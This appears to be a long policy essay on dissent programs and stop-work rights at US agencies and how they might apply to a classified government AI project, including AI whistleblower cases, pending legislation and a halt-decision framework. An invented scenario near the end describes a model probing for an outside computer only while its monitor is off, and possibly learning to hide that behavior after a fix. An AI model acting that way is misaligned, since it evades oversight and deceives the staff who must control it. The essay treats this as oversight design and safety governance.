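| NRC differing professional opinion (2023 rules) | Established technical, legal or policy positions | Usually the head of the office that issued the position | A little over 3 a year, 2010–2018 |
| DOE differing professional opinion | Technical issues of environment, safety and health | A senior manager, sometimes from the contractor | No figure in POGO's review |
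| State Dissent Channel | Foreign policy | Nobody has to decide | About 5–10 a year, apart from a surge in the late 1970s |

The State Department's Dissent Channel can bring a neglected view to senior leaders. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes used it to criticize how the department divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and his message prompted leaders to reconsider. Joseph Cassidy challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq and heard much later that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

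### Few objections and a lasting fear

None of the three agencies appears to publish the share of objections that change a decision, and the best-known successes don't show how many other objections failed. POGO found it was not uncommon for objections at the NRC to lead the agency to clarify or change its policies. In 2019, for example, an employee lost a dispute about reactor fuel, appealed, and got the agency to clarify its policies.

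Low use is also hard to interpret. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) pointed out that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and that nobody can count the disagreements staff settle informally. Senior managers largely agreed that the NRC should keep its dissent programs even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is reasonable for a regulator that values openness, but an engineer who expects an accident needs a program that can change the decision.

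The evidence about retaliation is discouraging. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported a negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In 2013, 75% of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said they had received a worse performance rating as a result. These were small groups reporting their own impressions, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But in a 2015 survey of the whole agency, 20% of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

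This fear has lasted for decades. A review panel told the NRC that people who had filed objections saw the process as dangerous to their careers, and auditors had found the same impression in 1987 (NRC, 2002). *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that in 2018 the NRC circulated a 100-page study of reprisal by Renee Pedersen, who had managed the dissent programs for years. Troy Pruett, a senior manager who had filed an objection himself, complained in 2017 that executives called such filings "nuclear bombs".

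In the 1990s the State Department's inspector general found that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates for using the Dissent Channel. The secretary of state reprimanded Smith, but she kept her job. In 2017 more than 1,000 department employees signed a message against President Trump's travel ban. It leaked, and the White House press secretary said the signers should "get with the program or they can go". The message's main author told POGO that she had not suffered retaliation but believed one other person had.

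### Who can stop the work

Stop-work authority lets someone halt a dangerous task immediately, whereas a dissent process can take months. Under DOE's 2006 worker safety rule, a contractor's employee may refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm and that there is no time to use the normal reporting system. Workers may also stop a job when they find people exposed to an imminently dangerous condition or another serious hazard. They don't need a manager's permission, but they must use this authority responsibly and follow the site's approved procedures.

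A worker who stops a job does not decide when it restarts. Under detailed procedures written by the contractor, supervisors and safety staff generally fix the hazard or explain why it is safe to continue. DOE's contracting officer can also order a contractor to stop work for safety reasons and decide when it resumes. The contractor can't claim extra time or money for that delay, so it has a reason to prevent the problem.

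The right to refuse dangerous work extends beyond DOE. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protected two maintenance workers from punishment for refusing to step onto a wire screen. A colleague had fallen through the screen and died less than two weeks before they refused. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a right to refuse one's own duties does not include a right to halt a whole project.

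In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops at a set point unless the leader solves the problem first. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, so workers are less reluctant to use the cord.

These rules suit visible hazards that threaten someone now. They would have been little use to Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford, because the mixers he worried about did not yet put any worker in immediate danger.

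### Can other organizations copy this?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents, however well they are managed. These are systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects and where trouble spreads too quickly for people to intervene. Extra safety devices may make such a system harder to understand.

La Porte, Roberts and Rochlin were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and found that some organizations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organizations" trained constantly, kept backups, and in an emergency gave authority to whoever understood the problem, whatever their rank.

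In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to support the optimists, but Sagan found many close calls in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

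Sagan also argued that organizations learn badly from such incidents, because people who fear blame hide their mistakes and secrecy makes mistakes easier to hide. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how certain organizations worked, and had not promised that others could achieve the same results or that accidents would never happen. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, and mainly disagree about how much to trust a good safety record.

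The Navy's history gives Sagan some support. The Navy had run SUBSAFE for more than 50 years when its destroyers in Japan were sailing with expired certifications, so SUBSAFE's discipline had not spread across the service. But the Navy has applied similar certification rules to the computerized steering of newer submarines, which suggests the method can work for software when engineers can specify safe behavior in advance.

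SUBSAFE's engineers also had advantages. They knew that flooding was the danger, could calculate the pressure on a pipe, and could compare each part with a written standard. The Navy accepted delays because 129 people had died. An organization with a new technology could copy the separate safety office and its power to refuse approval, but it would still have to decide what evidence to require for a certificate. Until it did, the office might have to choose between refusing almost everything and approving systems it couldn't properly judge.

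### Signs of weakening in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has come under the most visible pressure. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulatory actions to the White House for review, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*. So even if an employee persuaded the NRC's leaders to change a rule, the White House could still reject the change.

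The NRC revised its dissent program in March 2026 to cut the time each objection takes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The change followed a law and an executive order meant to speed up reactor licensing. The article quotes Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, as saying that open debate leads to a "more technically rigorous decision". A faster process could help dissenters, since most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. But most dissenters in a 2018 survey cared more about the process's effectiveness than its speed, so the change will weaken the program if reviewers save time by examining objections less carefully.

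Elsewhere the signs are mixed. DOE loosened its internal rules in August 2026, which led lawmakers to fear the loss of formal ways to resolve disputes. In 2025 the State Department added "fidelity" to its criteria for promoting diplomats. This could discourage them from using the Dissent Channel, even though the channel's rules don't depend on that criterion. Outsiders would have more trouble detecting a decline in SUBSAFE or Naval Reactors, because few of those programs' audits are public.

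In September 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its overhaul of nuclear regulation, along with management's responses. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), covered 27 sets of new or revised rules and gave the agency 15 days to reply. The request meant that employees' written objections could reach Congress even if managers had rejected them.

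## What AI safety staff could do if their work became classified

Most AI safety researchers work for private companies. They have nothing like the NRC's formal dissent process, but they can quit, explain why in public and join a competitor. Classifying their research would take away most of those options, leaving them with official channels that Congress and the agencies designed for other kinds of complaint.

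### What is already secret

As of early December 2026, the US government had no publicly known project to build the most advanced AI models. It uses companies' models instead, and the Pentagon runs some of them on classified networks (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In May, the Commerce Department's AI testing center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before release, including in classified environments (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

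The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made some of this testing more secret by telling agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack computers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order calls for nondisclosure and insider-risk rules, but it contains no procedure for an employee who thinks officials are ignoring a bad result, and it does not require reports to Congress.

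By August 3 officials had finished the detailed framework for these reviews, but they would not publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A columnist at Semafor agreed that nobody would trust secret safety tests for drugs or cars, but argued that the government had little to hide yet. That argument will weaken as officials accumulate test results.

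In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders have trouble checking an informal reporting line. The center's staff may also be unsure whose instructions to follow if the White House and the department disagree about a test.

### An AI company that said no

Anthropic, a leading AI company, objected when the Pentagon wanted to use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Pentagon's wording because US law permits domestic surveillance, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

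After the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying these actions "slim", and the judge struck down the designation as retaliation. But an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear that case, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

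The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. But banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went much further than choosing another supplier. The dispute was about permitted uses, not a dangerous test result, so it is only indirect evidence of how the Pentagon would treat a safety researcher.

By September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake because the model might fall behind its competitors. Having several suppliers also makes one company's refusal less likely to stop the military from going ahead.

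### Proposals for a national project

A single government-run project would be a much bigger change. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all cognitive work. That June, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028, with its core researchers working in a secure facility. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), partly because it could provoke sabotage by China.

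Today, a company's staff usually see a model fail before any government tester does, and their findings are trade secrets rather than classified information. In a national project, officials could classify the research from the first experiment onward.

### How AI staff object now

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024 and a published policy that forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that the policy's protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak security, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

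Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned that April and refused to sign an exit agreement with a clause barring him from criticizing the company. He risked losing shares that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million and that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox reported on the agreements in May, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and released most former employees from it. Anthropic removed similar terms from its agreements.

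On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers asked AI companies to create anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that ban it, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and pointed to its hotline and a new safety committee.

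The most widely read warning came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). His post passed 150 million views. Coxon left after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported the warning and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

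*Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes Michael, the Pentagon official, dismissing Coxon's post as "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". He said the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms. Coxon had made a broad prediction, so Michael had no particular test result to answer. But he also leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster. A researcher inside a military program might have to persuade him, or someone with the same job, to slow that effort down.

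These protests clearly changed how AI companies treat departing staff, and they contributed to new legislation. There is much less evidence that any of them stopped or delayed a particular model. OpenAI could fix its exit agreements quickly because the change was easy to make and the practice was embarrassing. Coxon objected to the direction of the whole industry, which no single manager could change. Some internal objections may have delayed or altered a model without becoming public, so the published record probably understates how often staff succeed.

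### A state law and a federal bill

California's general whistleblower law protected employees who reported lawbreaking, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, which partly filled that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced a federal bill that year, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

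| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Protected warnings | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security gap that could let someone steal advanced AI |
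| Who can receive them | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people at the company | Regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, and certain people at the employer |
| Classified information | No permission to disclose it | No mention, but the disclosure must be a "lawful act" |
| Federal government staff | Not covered | Not mentioned |

SB 53 would do little for someone in a classified program, because a state cannot authorize people to reveal federal secrets. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so if the military used a model lawfully but dangerously, a company researcher who reported the danger might have no protection.

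The federal bill is broader. An employee who suffered reprisal could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide within 180 days, ask for a jury trial in federal court. Those who won would get their jobs back and double their lost pay. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) describes restrictive company agreements as one of the main reasons for the bill. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

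The phrase "lawful act" would matter most in secret work. The bill lets staff approach any member of Congress, but a researcher who gave a member classified test results through an unapproved route would be breaking secrecy rules, and would probably lose the bill's protection. The bill has no exception for intelligence work, so it might help a contractor's employee who followed those rules more than existing intelligence law does. But it does not mention security clearances, and courts would probably still refuse to review the loss of one.

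Government employees would probably gain nothing from the bill, because courts generally require Congress to state clearly that people may sue the federal government, and the bill's definition of an employer does not mention federal agencies. A researcher who moved from a company to a national project could therefore lose the bill's protections for AI staff and have to rely on the older rules for civil servants or intelligence employees.

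In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) generally support the bill but think it would probably not protect early warnings about highly speculative future harms. It would not protect disclosures to the press or watchdog groups either. They defend these limits as a way to keep disgruntled employees from giving trade secrets to competitors. The EU's AI Act has a different gap, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

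### Which tools would survive

Coxon could name the companies he had worked for, describe what his colleagues believed and give interviews, but someone who resigned from a classified project could often say little more than that they had left. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb, and the project continued without him. He recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he was asked not to discuss his decision with colleagues, and that the agreed explanation was worry about his wife in Poland.

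Quitting would also be a bigger sacrifice if one project employed everyone at the frontier. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter, now work at Anthropic, but a researcher who resigned from a national project might have to leave the field. Losing several hard-to-replace experts at once would still hurt the project, so staff would have some leverage if they privately threatened to resign.

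Staff who gave classified findings to the press would risk prison, whereas before classification they risked losing money. Journalists could still look for unclassified records. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit revealed the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. But the act exempts properly classified documents, so outsiders would be much less likely to obtain the results of a failed test.

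Company staff can consult any lawyer who will take the case. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the people who wrote the 2024 letter for free. Since 2016, federal law has let employees share trade secrets in confidence with a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher with classified evidence could show it only to a government-approved lawyer, so the agency the researcher wanted to challenge could influence who gave advice.

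Outside experts would also be harder to reach. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent AI researchers, endorsed the 2024 letter, which made it harder to dismiss as the complaint of a few unhappy employees. A classified project could shut out such experts, and even allied governments. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers while it took steps to secure US systems, according to the Reuters report *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Securing those systems first is a sensible aim, but in the meantime the British testers could not confirm or challenge the American results.

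Prepublication review would make publishing slower and less certain. Companies also restrict what their researchers publish, so the change would be smaller than it first appears. Its effects could still last for years, because published work lets strangers judge a researcher's competence. Someone who had spent five years on secret papers would have less to show if they later needed the public to believe them.

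Going to Congress is the option most likely to remain available. Saunders testified openly about his worries to a Senate committee in September 2024. A cleared researcher would usually have to approach the intelligence committees through an official procedure, and members might hear the evidence only in closed session. But the researcher would have a legally defined route to Congress, which most company employees lack. The main problem would be delay. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took more than eight months to reach congressional leaders, and a company can release several new models in that time.

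### Twenty witnesses or three

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who could report a problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that under the White House framework, employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used it. Limiting access makes theft less likely. The logs could later prove who had known about a failure, but they could also help managers identify the person who reported it.

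Suppose each person who sees a dangerous result has a 20% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With n witnesses, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 98.8% for 20 witnesses but only 48.8% for three. Each of the three would need about a 77% chance of reporting to match the group of 20.

Having more witnesses also makes a second report much more likely, which matters because managers can easily dismiss one person as mistaken or difficult. The last row of the table drops the assumption of independence:

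| Chance of hearing about the problem | 20 witnesses | 3 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| At least one report, if people decide independently | 98.8% | 48.8% |
| At least two reports, if people decide independently | 93.1% | 10.4% |
| At least one report, if everyone stays silent in half of all programs | 50.0% | 39.2% |

For the last row, suppose leaders welcome bad news in half of programs. Each witness in those programs reports with probability 0.4, and nobody reports in the other half. The average probability per witness is still 0.2, but adding witnesses can never raise the overall chance of a report above 50%.

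Real witnesses are unlikely to decide independently whether to speak up. They often have the same boss, face the same threat and have seen what happened to the last person who complained. In a large group, each may also assume that someone else has already spoken up.

AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017, but the public did not know how restrictive they were until Kokotajlo spoke out in 2024. If each of 500 people had independently had a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about 0.7% (0.99^500). The most likely explanation for their silence is that they all faced the same contractual threat.

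People can also encourage each other. After Coxon's post, Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly supported him while keeping their jobs. Compartments would make that kind of support less likely.

The figure of 0.2 is invented, and the real figure might vary with the size of the group. Three witnesses may each feel more responsible than 20 would, or more afraid because managers could easily guess who had talked. The calculation can't predict how often people in a secret program would report problems. It does show that if the number of witnesses fell sharply, the program would have to make each one far more willing to speak to compensate.

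### What a government job might improve

Some researchers could gain legal protection by becoming government employees. Federal law protects most civil servants who report a danger even when no law has been broken, and private employees have no general equivalent. Intelligence staff have weaker remedies, so the benefit would depend heavily on which agency ran the project.

Civil servants also don't receive company shares. Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticize OpenAI, and few people would do the same. A government researcher would not lose shares by objecting or become richer because a model launched on time, but could still lose a security clearance.

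A national project might also reduce commercial pressure. When companies compete, a manager can answer a warning by saying that a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead. If the government ran the only advanced project in the country, it could pause without losing ground to another American developer. Officials might still refuse to pause because of competition with China, but cleared researchers could see some of the intelligence on China's progress and challenge exaggerated claims about it.

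The head of such a project could act on a researcher's warning more decisively than the head of one company among several. But that official would control the researcher's funding and access to the models, and no American competitor would be running similar tests that might prove the researcher right.

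## Designs for dissent and stop-work rights in a government AI project

Before it trains its first model, a government AI project could decide who may object and who may stop work. In 2025 the researcher Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse published a plan for this, after interviewing experts on AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should run such a project. Her plan borrows from the NRC's dissent panels and Toyota's stop cord, and adds a board with the legal power to stop the project from continuing.

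### Reports, disputes and anonymity

Technical teams would have to report on a model at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever its effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown by a set amount, and whenever it showed a capability on a fixed list. The rules would name the tests to run, so managers could not avoid a bad result by skipping a test. Teams would have to report a dangerous capability well before it was strong enough to require a halt.

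The reports would go to the board, selected executive branch officials, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

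Filing a required report should carry less social risk than volunteering a warning, because the researcher isn't accusing anyone. But if an organization demands more reports than its staff can honestly complete, they may falsify some, as happened with the Army's training records.

Government employees and contractors would take disagreements to a dissent channel. The channel would have to resolve each dispute, as the NRC's process does, and not just inform leaders of it. Members of the audit team could sit on the panel hearing the dispute, and the dissenter could appeal. A surrogate could present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, though this would work better on a large team than in a small compartment.

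Hastings-Woodhouse also wants Congress to state that whistleblower laws cover people who use a dissent channel; nobody has yet tested whether they do. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover forecasts of danger, which current law handles badly. If an intelligence agency ran the project, Congress would also have to remove the contractor law's exception for intelligence work.

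### Easy to stop, harder to restart

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking a designated point of contact, and no one else would be needed to carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid interacting with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

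Before training resumed, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it. The same requirement would apply before a new training run, after its first main stage, before staff used the model internally, and before they gave it access to more systems. As in the Navy's SUBSAFE program, the people who want to proceed would have to prove that doing so is safe.

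Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses and thinks the project should accept them. A government project created to win a race would be strongly tempted to accept weak safety cases instead of pausing.

### One halt, hour by hour

In this invented scenario, the one-hour deadline and the order of escalation come from the plan.

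At 2 a.m., a junior researcher is watching a model train on programming tasks. The logs show it trying to reach a computer outside its training environment. The attempts stop whenever a monitoring program is running, a pattern she has never seen before. She calls the point of contact, who saves the model's current state and stops the run at 2:15.

The researcher now has until 3:15 to justify the halt in a report to the compliance and risk teams. Her manager arrives at 2:40 and wants to restart. He argues that earlier models made similar attempts without doing harm, and that a recent briefing put a Chinese project only weeks behind.

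The plan needs a clearer rule for what happens if nobody approves extending a halt. It requires senior approval for an extension, which could mean that training restarts without it, but it also requires a safety case before training resumes. If training restarted by default, the manager could restart it just by keeping the right person from signing. The halt could instead last until somebody with authority ends it.

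By 5 a.m. the risk team has repeated the test and found the same pattern. It alerts the board and a designated official in the executive branch, and the board meets over a secure link at 9. The manager repeats his warning about China, and the board checks it with the project's intelligence division. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep this division separate from the teams building the model so that it has less reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. The division puts the American lead at about six months. A three-day halt would use less than 2% of that, so the board extends the halt until Friday.

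On Friday the team reports that some training tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for finding files outside its environment. The team has corrected those tasks, retrained the model from an earlier saved version and seen no further attempts. Four of the board's five members vote to resume. The fifth worries that the model has only learned to hide the behavior better, a risk Hastings-Woodhouse also raises about quick fixes. Three days of tests can't rule this out.

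### What a halt costs

A simple rule for such decisions is to halt when p × H > C. Here p is the probability that continuing would cause a harm that the halt would prevent, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose an idle project wastes $2 million an hour and the accident would cost $10 billion. Both figures are only illustrative. A halt is then worthwhile if p is higher than C/H:

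| Length of halt | Cost of delay | Probability of harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2 million | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 days | $144 million | 1.44%, or about 1 in 70 |
| 30 days | $1.44 billion | 14.4%, or about 1 in 7 |

A junior researcher's suspicion can easily justify an hour's halt but not a month's. This is a good argument for requiring more senior approval as a halt gets longer.

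False alarms add up in a large project. If each of 2,000 technical workers mistakenly halted work once every ten years, the project would have 200 false alarms a year. If each halt lasted an hour and cost $2 million, the yearly total would be $400 million. To pay for itself, the right to halt work would have to cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by at least 4 percentage points. If each worker made such a mistake once a century, there would be 20 false alarms a year, and a cut of 0.4 points would be enough.

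Even if the stop-work right only breaks even, reviewers would see 5,000 false alarms for every accident prevented (200/0.04). They could easily start approving restarts without looking closely, as NASA's managers came to accept damaged O-rings. The project could make false alarms less disruptive by letting staff cut off a suspect model's access to other systems while training continued, if that were enough to contain the danger.

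### When people disagree about the odds

The rule works best when people roughly agree on p, because otherwise their disagreement about the danger becomes a disagreement about the halt. Suppose the researcher in the scenario thinks there is a 5% chance of a $10 billion accident, while her manager puts it at 0.01%. Her estimate gives an expected loss of $500 million, which easily justifies the three-day halt, but his gives $1 million, which doesn't.

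Averaging their estimates doesn't settle it either. The ordinary average is about 2.5%, which favors halting. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.22%, which favors restarting. Statisticians have reasons for using each, so the board could end up arguing about which one to use.

Experts disagree widely about the larger danger too. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed 12 current or former researchers at leading AI companies about the chance of losing control of an AI far more capable than people. Typical estimates ranged from 10% to 80%. Even if experts agreed on a figure for that long-term risk, it would be of little use in judging the risk of a single training run.

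The other two terms are also open to dispute. If H includes human extinction, some people would set it so high that even a one-in-a-million chance justified an indefinite halt. The manager can make a similar argument for restarting. If a three-day delay had a 1 in 10,000 chance of handing China an advantage worth $10 trillion, that risk would add $1 billion to C. The halt would then be justified only if p exceeded 11%.

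A law can set a threshold for how much harm must be at stake before it applies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, a bill Anthropic proposed in 2026 would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. But somebody would still have to estimate how likely that harm was.

The project would do better to agree in advance on behavior that requires a halt, such as evading a monitor. If the manager and the researcher then disagreed about whether the model had done it, they could test it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends such thresholds but concedes that nobody has a complete list. For behavior that isn't on the list, a short halt is often worth the delay because it gives people time to gather evidence, such as the photographs of the wing that Columbia's engineers wanted.

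### How the plan could fail

A saboteur could trigger halts while claiming to be cautious. This is a serious worry, since Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse considers limiting staff to requesting a halt, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. That would frustrate a saboteur but could be too slow if a model might escape within minutes. The one-hour limit is a better safeguard. A saboteur who triggered a one-hour halt every day would waste about 4% of the training time and soon attract attention. The project could then withdraw that person's right to halt, but managers might do the same to an honest critic, so someone outside the team should have to approve the withdrawal.

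Sending reports to more people also makes leaks more likely. Harris and Harris warn that officials will have to restrict information about the project's major decisions for this reason. But everyone on the plan's list of recipients could hold a clearance, and an alert could describe what a model did without explaining how to build it. The larger risk is that managers will cite leaks as a reason to shorten the list.

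The board could also fall under the control of the people it oversees. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to include civilian experts, appointed in the same way as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five seats and allows at most three members from one party. But that board now has only one member. If the AI project could proceed whenever its board lacked a quorum, a president could disable the board by leaving seats empty. If the project had to stop, the president would have a strong reason to fill the seats, perhaps with loyalists. Requiring four of five votes to restart the project would help, because any two independent members could then block a restart, although two overly cautious members could too.

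Under the plan, a president could order a halt, but only the board could approve a restart. A president might get around the board by dismissing its members or claiming a constitutional power to overrule it. Congress could make that politically riskier by requiring the president to sign any override personally and send the reasons to the intelligence committees within a day.

A stop-work right is most likely to fail because staff learn not to use it, just as airline pilots seldom abort a landing when they should. A surrogate can't help much, because the person who triggers a halt has to justify it within the hour. An AI project could rehearse halts on small training runs, which might help. The State Department holds similar exercises for CRITIC messages, aiming to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

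Leaders could also watch for a suspicious lack of halts. If 2,000 people each independently had a 1% chance of triggering a halt in a given year, the chance of no halts that year would be about 1 in 500 million (0.99^2000). A year without any would be strong evidence that people had stopped using their right to stop work.

### Oversight that doesn't depend on a junior researcher

Harris and Harris put more responsibility on senior people. In their design, the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would all have to approve the riskiest training runs. A full-time expert ombudsman for AI control would report directly to the project's leaders and have some authority over the project's work. Staff would have a duty to report problems, and overseers would talk to researchers directly and constantly. Dozens of people in companies and government had complained to Harris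 and Harris that companies' policy teams filter what officials hear.

These measures would help a warning reach the top even if nobody wanted to dissent formally. But they would not let the researcher stop a run at 2 a.m., so a project would benefit from both designs.

Another approach is to place outside evaluators among the staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The arrangement is voluntary, and the AI policy group ARI (2026) and other organizations argued in a letter to Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

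The SAFE AI Act would make this kind of access compulsory. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of the bill on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a draft of the text on December 2 (Targeted News Service). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The commerce secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model. The secretary's power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

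*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes examiners with full access to companies' facilities and models, and compares them to the Pentagon staff who already work inside weapons contractors' plants. It would also require independent testing before the government used an AI system in high-risk military or intelligence missions.

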